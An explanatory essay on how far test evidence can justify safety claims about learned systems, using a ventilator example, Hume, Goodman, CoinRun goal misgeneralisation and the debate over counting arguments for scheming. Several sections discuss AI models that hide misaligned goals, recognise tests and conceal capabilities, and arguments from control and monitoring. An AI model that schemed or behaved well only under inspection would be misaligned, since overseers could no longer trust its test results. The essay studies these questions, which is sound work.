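# How far inductive evidence can justify safety claims about learned systems

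## Safety claims, safety cases and learned behaviour

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given setting, will cause a given harm no more often than a stated limit. Engineers have made such claims about reactors and aircraft for decades, and now also make them about learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a designer. Learned systems include programs that read medical scans and the large language models behind chatbots.

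Testers can run a learned system on many cases and count its failures, but its users will give it other cases. Any conclusion about those cases rests on inductive inference, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it can be false even if everything the testers reported is true. Philosophers have disagreed about what justifies such inferences since David Hume's work in the eighteenth century. For safety the problem is also practical, because whoever decides whether to switch the system on needs to know how much warrant the tests give. Warrant is what justifies believing a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, and a lucky guess can be true without it.

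### The parts of a safety claim

*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) uses an example from intensive care. A patient who cannot breathe unaided is connected to a ventilator by a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube too early or too late harms the patient. A learned system can use information such as the level of sedation and the mode of ventilation to predict whether the patient is ready to come off the ventilator.

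"The system is safe" is too loose a statement to test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines safety from catastrophes more precisely. It requires an estimate that the probability of a catastrophe, for particular AI systems in a specific setting over a fixed "deployment window", is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The same five parts (outcome, system, setting, period and threshold) can be specified for the ventilator. The details below are invented.

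| Part | Ventilator example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | One trained version, with its cut-off score for "ready" | Retraining, or a new cut-off, changes the behaviour |
| Setting | One London hospital, with clinicians who have had training on the system | Other patients and other staff may bring out other errors |
| Harm | Removal of the tube from a patient who still needs it | Late removal is a different harm and needs its own limit |
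| Limit | At most 1 in 20 of the removals that the system recommends | Without a number, no result could count against the claim |
| Period | Twelve months from installation | Patients and hospital practice change |

Developers often offer a performance score instead of a safety case. In Kaas and Habli's example, a developer calls the system safe because its AUC was 0.94. AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient who is ready a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't set the cut-off above which a patient is classed as ready.

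A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose the scores of the ready and the unready patients follow two bell curves of equal width, and that half the patients are ready. With an AUC of 0.94, a cut-off low enough to catch 90% of the ready patients also lets through about 18% of the unready ones, so about 1 recommended removal in 6 is a mistake. A stricter cut-off that catches only half of the ready patients lets through about 1.4% of the unready, and the mistakes fall to about 1 in 37. If clinicians follow every recommendation, the strict setting meets the limit in the table and the lax one breaks it badly, on the same 0.94. (The strict setting also keeps half of the ready patients on the ventilator longer than they need, which is why late removal has to have a limit of its own.)

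Choosing 1 in 20 as the acceptable limit is a value judgement, but once the limit is set, whether the system stays within it is a question of fact.

### Specified and learned behaviour

A programmer could also write the rule by hand, so that the program recommends removal only if the sedation score is below one stated value and blood oxygen is above another. A reviewer can compare that code with the written requirement, and in a program this small, a single comparison covers every possible patient.

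For the learned version, developers collect records of past patients and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on the connections between its artificial neurons, until the outputs fit the records. The weights determine what the system will do for any input, but no text states the rule they amount to. Kaas and Habli point out that seeing every connection and weight is not enough to know the system's logic, even for its designers. They imagine a regulator asking why the ventilator system takes in ethnicity, gender and age. The developer answers that these were in the training data and were kept as inputs, and that later analysis estimated their importance as near zero. Anyone could read a handwritten rule to see whether age matters, but with the learned system someone has to analyse the finished product to find out, and the result may be mistaken.

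According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers train language models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. By contrast, *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists what older safety engineering assumed: a correct and complete specification before operation, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context, and a responsible human to fall back on. The paper's own example, an automatic emergency brake that uses machine learning to perceive the road, already lacks the human fallback because it has to act faster than a driver could.

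Still, the difference between written and learned systems is one of degree. A specification can fail to match the function people intended, a mismatch that Rueß and Burton call a "semantic gap". A program that implements the sedation rule perfectly is dangerous if the rule's value is wrong for elderly patients. Engineers also test handwritten code, because reading it does not catch every error, and they estimate how often a hardware component fails by watching such components fail. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes long-standing doubts about whether they are practical even for modest software. Learned systems also have written components, such as the cut-off score and any filter around the model. But they depend more on observed behaviour, which has to support conclusions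 that a reader could have drawn from the text of a small specified program.

### Inductive support and what defeats it

Support is deductive when true premises guarantee the conclusion. If the code blocks removal whenever sedation is above a certain value, and this patient is above it, the system will not recommend removal (provided the computer runs the code correctly). Inductive support makes a conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it. A test of the learned system might give an argument like this:

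- Of the removals that the system recommended in a test at the London hospital, 3% would have been mistakes.
- The patients and staff it will meet in use resemble those in the test in every respect that affects its errors.
- So about 3% of the removals it recommends in use will be mistakes.

The conclusion could still be wrong by chance, because a finite sample can happen to be favourable. One could make the argument deductive by replacing the premise about resemblance with a stronger one, that the error rate in use equals the rate in the test. But nobody has observed that the two rates are equal, so this only moves the doubt from the inference to the premise. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, on whose work Kaas and Habli draw, used "warrant" in a narrower sense, for a proposition like this that justifies the step from data to claim. Specialists often leave the warrant unstated among themselves,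 but a clinician hearing about the 0.94 would need it explained.

The premise about resemblance compares the test distribution, the mix of situations a system meets in testing, with the deployment distribution, the mix it meets in use. The training distribution is the mix it learned from. Testers normally keep their test cases separate from the training cases, because a system can do well on examples it has already fitted and badly on new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations of training or testing and those of use. Kaas and Habli imagine the ventilator system learning from patients at King's College Hospital in London and then going into service at the University of Tokyo Hospital, where it might systematically misjudge who is ready. The shift can also be in how hard people try to make a system misbehave. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model's users may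 together put far more effort than its evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to ignore its restrictions.

A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the hospital's own records for the first month show that one recommended removal in eight was a mistake, that is evidence against the claim of 1 in 20, whatever the test found. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If half of the test patients turn out to have been in the training data, the system may still be safe, but the test is no longer much reason to think so. Learning that untrained staff will operate the system weakens the test's support in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the idea of defeaters to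 whole safety arguments, as part of a method for assigning them a level of confidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It is written for someone else to examine. Lee and colleagues describe a common form that consists of a claim, which is true or false; evidence, such as test results; and an argument, which explains why the evidence bears on the claim. The main claim usually splits into smaller ones, which for the ventilator might cover the error rate on local patients, the training of staff, and what happens when a sensor fails.

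*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them later, after disasters of their own. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and left it to operators to show how they met those goals. Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed.

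Clymer and colleagues gave an early classification of the arguments a developer might use to show that an advanced AI system is safe. An argument from inability holds that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. An argument from control holds that it could not do so given external safeguards such as monitoring. An argument from trustworthiness holds that it could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. They expected developers to rely on these in roughly that order as systems grew more powerful. All three are partly inductive. Even inability is usually inferred from a model's failure at a set of sample tasks, and the conclusion extends to tasks and methods that nobody tried.

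Companies have since taken up the idea. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed its safeguards for each stage: sandboxed (sealed-off) computing environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment during external use.

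### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Suppose a hospital accepts the safety case for the ventilator system. Does it now know that the system is safe, or does it merely believe so? Kaas and Habli answer that it can know. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- A safety claim describes how things are or will be.
- A person knows such a claim only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified.
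- A belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs. Reading and understanding the results of safety tests can be such a process.
- Safety cases use informal arguments, whose conclusions are open to exceptions, so even a reliable process will sometimes produce a false belief.
- The knowledge that a safety case gives is therefore fallible.

The reliability condition, which reflects a view known as process reliabilism, is meant to deal with luck. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by accident. For example, an assessor might read a careful report on version 3 of the ventilator system and conclude that the hospital's system is safe, unaware that the hospital has installed version 4, which happens to be safe as well. Kaas and Habli use the reliability condition to limit such cases and leave the wider debate about Gettier aside.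 Such cases can still occur, because relying on test reports can be reliable in general and still fail when someone mixes up the files.

Kaas and Habli think that even a better safety case could not give infallible knowledge that a learned system is safe, because a gap remains between what its developers meant it to do and what it does, its workings are opaque, and buyers can copy it into many settings at once. The term "fallible knowledge" needs care, however, because nobody can know something false. If the ventilator system later proves unsafe, the hospital never knew that it was safe, though its belief may have been justified at the time. On the day of the decision, the hospital cannot tell whether it has knowledge or a justified but false belief, but it can examine the warrant for that belief.

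On this account, the warrant depends on reliability, which nobody has measured for a new kind of system. The natural way to measure it is to compare a process's past verdicts with what happened afterwards. Lift cable inspection has a long record of this kind. For a language model unlike any before it, there are few past verdicts to compare, and for a rare and severe harm there may be no outcomes at all. The generality problem in epistemology adds a further difficulty. "Relying on a safety case" and "relying on a safety case for a new language model" both correctly describe the same process, but their success rates may differ greatly. The success rate is uncertain even under the broader description. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the critics' complaint that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and add that industries have adopted them because they look sensible.

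Independent checks are one way to learn how often a process errs, but there seem to be few of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot survey of ten papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, but it is unlikely to be more than half.

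A regulator has to tell good safety cases from bad ones before the outcomes are known. Strict reliabilism doesn't help with this, because it holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. It may still be right as a definition of justification.

A better reply is that the system may be new, but many of the methods behind its safety case are not, and people can check those methods separately. An auditor can plant known faults in a model and count how many the evaluators find, or give the same records to a second team and see whether it reaches the same error rate. The case can also draw on more than the final test. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test flights ended without a crash. They want safety cases for AI to record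 the corresponding decisions about data, training and monitoring. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that a safety case record which account of the system the decision relies on, what idealisations that account contains, and how it allows for being wrong. Navaie draws a comparison with medicine, where no trial covers every kind of patient, but common standards of evidence have made claims about treatments more reliable.

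This reply seems right, but it answers only part of the objection. Planted faults measure how well evaluators find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. Aircraft designers know which decisions matter partly because investigators found out why earlier aircraft crashed, and developers of learned systems have no comparable record linking training choices to rare failures. Inferring that a method that was reliable on old systems will be reliable on a new one is itself inductive. How much this weakens a safety claim depends on the harm. A patient taken off a ventilator too soon is usually back on it within days, so the hospital can compare each prediction with its outcome, and after a year it has a record of how well its way of judging the system works. For a harm that should never happen even once, there is no such record while things go well, so the justification has to come from the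 parts.

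## Why passing tests does not single out one learned behaviour

The argument about the London ventilator system rested on a premise that future patients resemble the test patients in every respect that affects errors. David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what could justify any premise of that kind. In modern terms, his argument runs as follows:

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
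2. An argument for that assumption must rest either on logic alone or on experience.
3. Logic alone cannot establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes.
4. Experience cannot establish it without circularity, because every argument from experience already relies on the assumption.
5. So no argument justifies the assumption, or the inferences that depend on it.

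Induction has worked well so far, but the usual defence, that it will therefore keep working, is itself an induction. John Maynard Keynes later argued more modestly that an inductive argument only gives its conclusion a probability relative to the evidence, and that this probability can be correct even if the conclusion turns out to be false. This answers the complaint that induction is uncertain, but it doesn't justify premise 4, because past cases still make future ones probable only if the two resemble each other. Hume didn't recommend giving up such inferences, which he thought people make out of habit and could not manage without.

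Hume's argument applies equally to all inductive inferences. It counts against trusting a lift cable as much as trusting a language model, so it gives a regulator no reason to be more careful with one than with the other.

### Goodman's new riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even if we grant Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past, we still don't know what to expect, because the future could resemble the past in many incompatible ways.

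His example uses an invented colour word. Fix some future time t. An object is *grue* if and only if either someone observes it before t and it is green, or nobody observes it before t and it is blue. (Nothing has to change colour at t.) Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before t, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald first dug up after t is blue.

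Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" for cases where the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, distinguishes Goodman's riddle from Hume's problem. Goodman accepts that nothing guarantees predictions about the future, but asks why people treat "green" as a legitimate basis for prediction and "grue" as a silly one when the data fit both equally well. The preference for "green" must rest on something other than the data, and Scorzato notes that after seventy years philosophers have no widely accepted account of what that is.

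Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from, so the mention of t in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is contrived. Let *bleen* apply to things observed before t that are blue, and to things not observed before t that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before t, and otherwise bleen", and to them "green" would look contrived. Scorzato extends the point to simplicity in general. A physicist can always invent a symbol Ξ that packs a whole theory into the equation Ξ = 0, so counting a theory's assumptions measures little except the choice of language.

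Goodman's own solution was that "green" is *projectible*, meaning fit to extend to new cases, because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds and to a sense of similarity that evolution might have shaped. Scorzato proposes comparing the complexity of theories only in formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with a central value and an error bar. Ξ generally cannot be measured this way. Each proposal relies on something besides the record of observations.

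### The coin and the right-hand wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of this problem, using a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a neural network that plays the game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore called for the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent became good at it.

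Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end, still avoiding the enemies. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

A success rate alone can hide which behaviour an agent has learned. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right, ignoring the coin, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Without that comparison, the agent would have seemed to be seeking the coin and often failing. The researchers attributed the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and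 lava. When they watched it play, they saw it jump against the end wall indefinitely in one level, with the coin in plain view behind it.

The agent might instead have learned to head for the end wall, rather than simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels in which the character could walk through that wall. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But another component of the same system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall. The same training had left two parts of the system with different generalisations, neither of which the researchers wanted.

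When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and further randomisation helped more. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000. The other 98,000 could not distinguish the two goals, because both lead to the same play there, and a million more levels of the same kind would not have helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in testing.

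The 2% figure does not hold in general. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese's position vary within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How much variation is enough depends on how strongly the training method favours the unwanted rule, which nobody could have determined from the training scores.

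All these experiments also depended on someone thinking of the rival. Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate that step. Their program compared the training levels with unrewarded levels in which the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The researchers showed that a person could pick the correct goal from a pair of pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version that pursued the average of both goals, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. This is encouraging for one game with two main rivals, but a language model in general use could have far more.

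### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, holds that no amount of variation would be enough. Arvan made the case in the journal *AI & Society* and then for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A large language model can meet an unlimited number of prompts and situations.
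2. Any body of tests covers a finite number of them. Some important situations, such as actually having power over people, cannot be among them, because nobody could test them safely.
3. For any finite record, infinitely many functions fit it. Some of these are aligned with human values, and others match the aligned ones on the record and depart from them later.
4. Studying a model's inner workings does not escape this, because researchers interpret those workings from a finite set of observations too.
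5. So no evidence that researchers could gather in advance can show that a model is aligned.

Arvan compares two functions. One is "tell humans the truth", and the other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. The date has passed, but the example also works with a future date.

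Premise 3 is correct, and it applies Goodman's point to behaviour. But "show" in the conclusion could mean "prove" or "give warrant for believing". If it means "prove", the conclusion follows, and the same holds for every other claim about the unobserved. If it means "give warrant for believing", the conclusion needs a further premise, that all the functions that fit the record are equally credible. Nothing in the argument supports that premise, and people constantly reject it. For example, every crossing so far fits both "this bridge will carry lorries" and "this bridge will carry lorries until the first Tuesday of next March", yet an engineer who has inspected the steel has good reason to believe the first claim and no reason to take the second seriously.

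The underdetermination argument applies to people too. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years might be disposed to be honest only until next March. The argument also threatens Arvan's own conclusion that the only way to get adequately aligned behaviour from AI is the way societies get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. The record of human behaviour fits both "responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until a certain date", so if underdetermination alone defeats a safety test, it also defeats the evidence that policing works.

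A good reply to the bridge example is that a system that pursues goals might have a reason to behave well under inspection, whereas steel behaves the same whether or not an inspector is looking. Arvan makes this point too, arguing that the best strategy for a system with misaligned goals is to hide them, and that language models already sometimes recognise tests and conceal what they can do. If a dangerous system hides its goals, we should expect it to do well on tests, so the hypothesis that it will behave badly outside them isn't arbitrary like the one about the first Tuesday of March.

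The reply seems right, but it differs from the argument about infinitely many functions because it needs only one rival function and reasons to take it seriously: that this model can tell a test from real use, that it has aims the tests would expose, and that it can plan to keep those aims hidden. Evidence can count for or against these claims about a particular system, and for a simple system they may be plainly false. If the ventilator network's inputs include neither the date nor anything that reveals it, the network cannot compute a rule that changes with the date. An engineer can establish this by reading the list of inputs, without running any tests. A language model that reads emails and news has no such limit. The philosopher John Norton holds more generally that inductions are justified by facts about their particular subject matter, not by a universal rule. On that view, we should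 expect the justification for inductions to differ between bridges, ventilator networks and chatbots.

### What the number of unsafe hypotheses implies

Arvan also concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment at any time, on any evidence, but this does not follow from the premise that the misaligned functions that fit the evidence vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to a model always being truthful and 0.1 to its being truthful only until some day. They divide the 0.1 among infinitely many hypotheses about when the lying starts: half to day 1, a quarter to day 2, an eighth to day 3, and so on. Ten truthful days rule out the first ten of these hypotheses and reduce the total probability of the rest to about 0.0001. Suppose instead that the whole 0.1 goes to the hypothesis that the model will start lying on day 1,000. After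 999 truthful days, the probability of that hypothesis is still 0.1. The number of deceptive hypotheses therefore does not determine how much truthful behaviour reduces the probability of deception.

Priors are the probabilities a person assigns to hypotheses before counting the evidence in question. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the evidence does not change the ratio between their probabilities. The number of unsafe hypotheses matters only through their total prior probability.

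The best-known argument from numbers in AI safety concerns scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets it out as follows:

1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, it has to value gold coins, something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself.
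2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because doing well in training helps it to gain the power to pursue that goal later (assuming that scheming is a good strategy at all).
3. In this sense, more of the possible models that get high reward are schemers than are not.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about its last step. The step would be sound if training picked at random among all the individual models that get high reward, but training may favour some types of model over others. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

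Carlsmith also gives a numerical example in which there are 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each small adjustment of the weights during training can at least halve the number of remaining candidate goals, about 100 adjustments are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large model may go through more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, so the calculation only shows how quickly selection can outweigh a large difference in numbers.

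Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, while admitting that it is informal and unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer that gets high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong account of why training would avoid these outcomes. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks, would be scheming.

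#### The parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with an argument of the same form. A network has to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits (matches its training data but fails elsewhere) can do almost anything on new data. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so training should produce networks that overfit.

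A network learned to add four-digit numbers from a training set of 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning answers to pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of those assignments get all 992 training problems right, so the training set is far from singling one out. An assignment picked at random from those that fit would answer roughly one new problem in 20,000 correctly, yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

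Experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Belrose and Pope, show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. The experimenters rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but no better than guessing on new cases. Their weights were close to those of good networks, but ordinary training did not find them and instead produced networks that scored 98.5% on new data.

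*Counting Arguments and AI*, by the blogger Gyges, likens counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible sequences work. This comparison is a weaker objection than the parody about overfitting. Carlsmith already grants that training selects strongly for high reward, and argues about the models that remain after that selection. Networks that overfit also remain after selection on the training data, yet counting them leads to the wrong prediction that trained networks will overfit.

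#### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They point out that it works for dice because manufacturers design dice to make it work. If the rule is applied instead to the angles at which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice will often end up balanced on a corner. It also gives every event a probability of one half if the possible outcomes are taken to be "it happens" and "it doesn't".

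A blog post from May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, discusses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

| What one picks at random | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
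|---|---|---|
| The chord's two endpoints | The second endpoint falls in the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| A point along a radius, with the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere in the disc | The midpoint is in an inner disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and "at random" does not say which method to use. Scheming has the same difficulty. Count possible goals, and nearly everything is a schemer. Count the four types of high-reward model that Carlsmith distinguishes, and the answer is 1 in 4. Count "schemer" and "not a schemer", and it is 1 in 2. (Carlsmith's 25% is a judgement and does not come from dividing by four.)

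The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests a restriction that could rescue the principle, which is to apply it only to whatever is most basic in the explanation of the outcome. If an AI's goals caused its behaviour as the destination set in a satnav causes the route, one could spread probability evenly over goals and derive the probabilities of behaviours from that. The parody about overfitting would then no longer parallel the original argument. Belrose and Pope deny that goals cause behaviour in this way. They hold that a network learns many rules of thumb for different contexts, and that people then describe the result as pursuing a goal.

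#### Replies to the parody

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, drawing on a point by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that the parody counts the wrong things. Many more settings of a network's weights produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, which tend to generalise, so a proper count does not predict overfitting. Whether it still predicts scheming then depends on simplicity. One commenter thought it might, because "pursue some goal or other, and do well in training for its sake" is a short description that leaves the goal open. Another asked what counting added once simplicity had determined how likely each possibility was. That question seems fair, because the number of wrong possibilities does not show how far off an estimate is. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all possible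 guesses about its bias are wrong, but nobody concludes that a guess near 0.6 is probably far off.

Carlsmith replied that before anyone had seen how networks behave, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight. Learning that they don't overfit corrects that estimate, but the finding bears on scheming only if we know which property makes training avoid overfitting and that schemers lack it. Carlsmith also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would start by giving each inhabitant a probability of about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make those odds correct.

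*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counts provide some evidence, but holds that they should carry less weight the further they are from how training works. A critic there objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The author replied that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs again and again. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces harmlessness as dependably.

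The parody does, I think any fair reader would grant, break the strict argument.

Most of the hypotheses that fit the training record can have almost no chance of being what training produces. This undermines arguments that infer a high probability of scheming from a count of hypotheses, but it gives much less support to Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. To show that, they need evidence about what training favours. They briefly offer some evidence that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on subtle cues. If that holds for the most capable models, it matters more than any count of hypotheses.

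### Which categories networks project

In defending the view that behaviour comes before goals, Belrose and Pope discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about frogs. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, and natural selection cannot favour either over the other. They reply that selection doesn't have to, because an animal or a network that behaves correctly in all the situations it is likely to encounter is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters in practice.

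That is reasonable as long as someone knows which situations are likely. In this sense, the CoinRun agent was aimed at the right thing until the coin moved. After a distribution shift, what happens depends on which features of the old situations the network extends to the new ones, which Goodman calls projection.

There is evidence that networks often generalise as people would. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of levels, the CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin, although many stranger rules also fitted those levels. Language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Under those theorems, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible patterns, but some patterns occur more often in the world than others.

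Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method. Someone who wanted the agent to reach lines would have discovered this preference only after changing the colours.

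Networks can use patterns that people do not perceive, as well as visible features such as colour and shape. Adversarial examples are inputs, often photographs, altered so slightly that people notice no change but a network gives the wrong answer. In *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these errors are just glitches. They altered pictures until a network misclassified them, for example by classifying a dog as a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs much better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people do not perceive them.

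*Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, discusses patterns that are useful for prediction but inscrutable to people, and connects them with older puzzles about which properties science should rely on. The patterns might be genuine regularities that human senses miss, in which case extending them to new cases could be justified. Or they might be artefacts of the way networks process images, in which case there is less reason to expect them to hold elsewhere. A network's accuracy on familiar data does not distinguish these possibilities.

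This makes the tester's job harder than it was in CoinRun. The researchers knew to move the coin because they had the concepts "coin" and "right" and could see that the two had always gone together. If the ventilator network relied on a faint pattern in the readings from one hospital's monitors, its testers might carefully vary the patients' age, weight and diagnosis without ever varying that pattern.

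## What licenses a prediction from test data to use

Random sampling lets testers account for patterns they don't know about and so can't vary on purpose. If the hospital tries the ventilator network on a random sample of the patients it will serve, the faint pattern in the monitor readings and the errors it causes should appear about as often in the test as in use. Probability theory can then bound how far the failure rate in the test is likely to be from the rate in use, without any assumptions about how the network works.

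### Hoeffding's bound

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard version of this limit in 1963. Suppose testers run a finished system on n cases, each an independent random draw from the same distribution. Let p be the system's true failure rate on that distribution, and q the share of test cases on which it fails. For any margin e above zero, the probability that p exceeds q by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²). The proof is short:

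1. Score each case 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then q is the average of n independent scores, each with mean p.
2. Pick any positive number s. Saying that p − q is at least e is the same as saying that exp(sn(p − q)) is at least exp(sne).
3. A quantity that is never negative and has mean m reaches a level L with probability at most m/L. So the probability in question is at most exp(−sne) times the mean of exp(sn(p − q)).
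4. Because the cases are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8), whatever p is.
5. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − sne). This is smallest at s = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²).

Setting exp(−2ne²) to 0.05 gives the margin at the 95% level, e = √(ln 20 / (2n)), so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For n = 10,000 the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. If 3% of 10,000 recommended removals in the test would have been mistakes, the upper limit is 4.2%, which is below the hospital's maximum of 5%. With only 500 recommended removals and the same 3% error rate, the margin is 5.5 points and the upper limit is 8.5%. Hoeffding's bound is loose when failures are rare, because it has to hold for every possible p. An exact calculation from 15 mistakes in 500 gives an upper limit of about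 4.6%.

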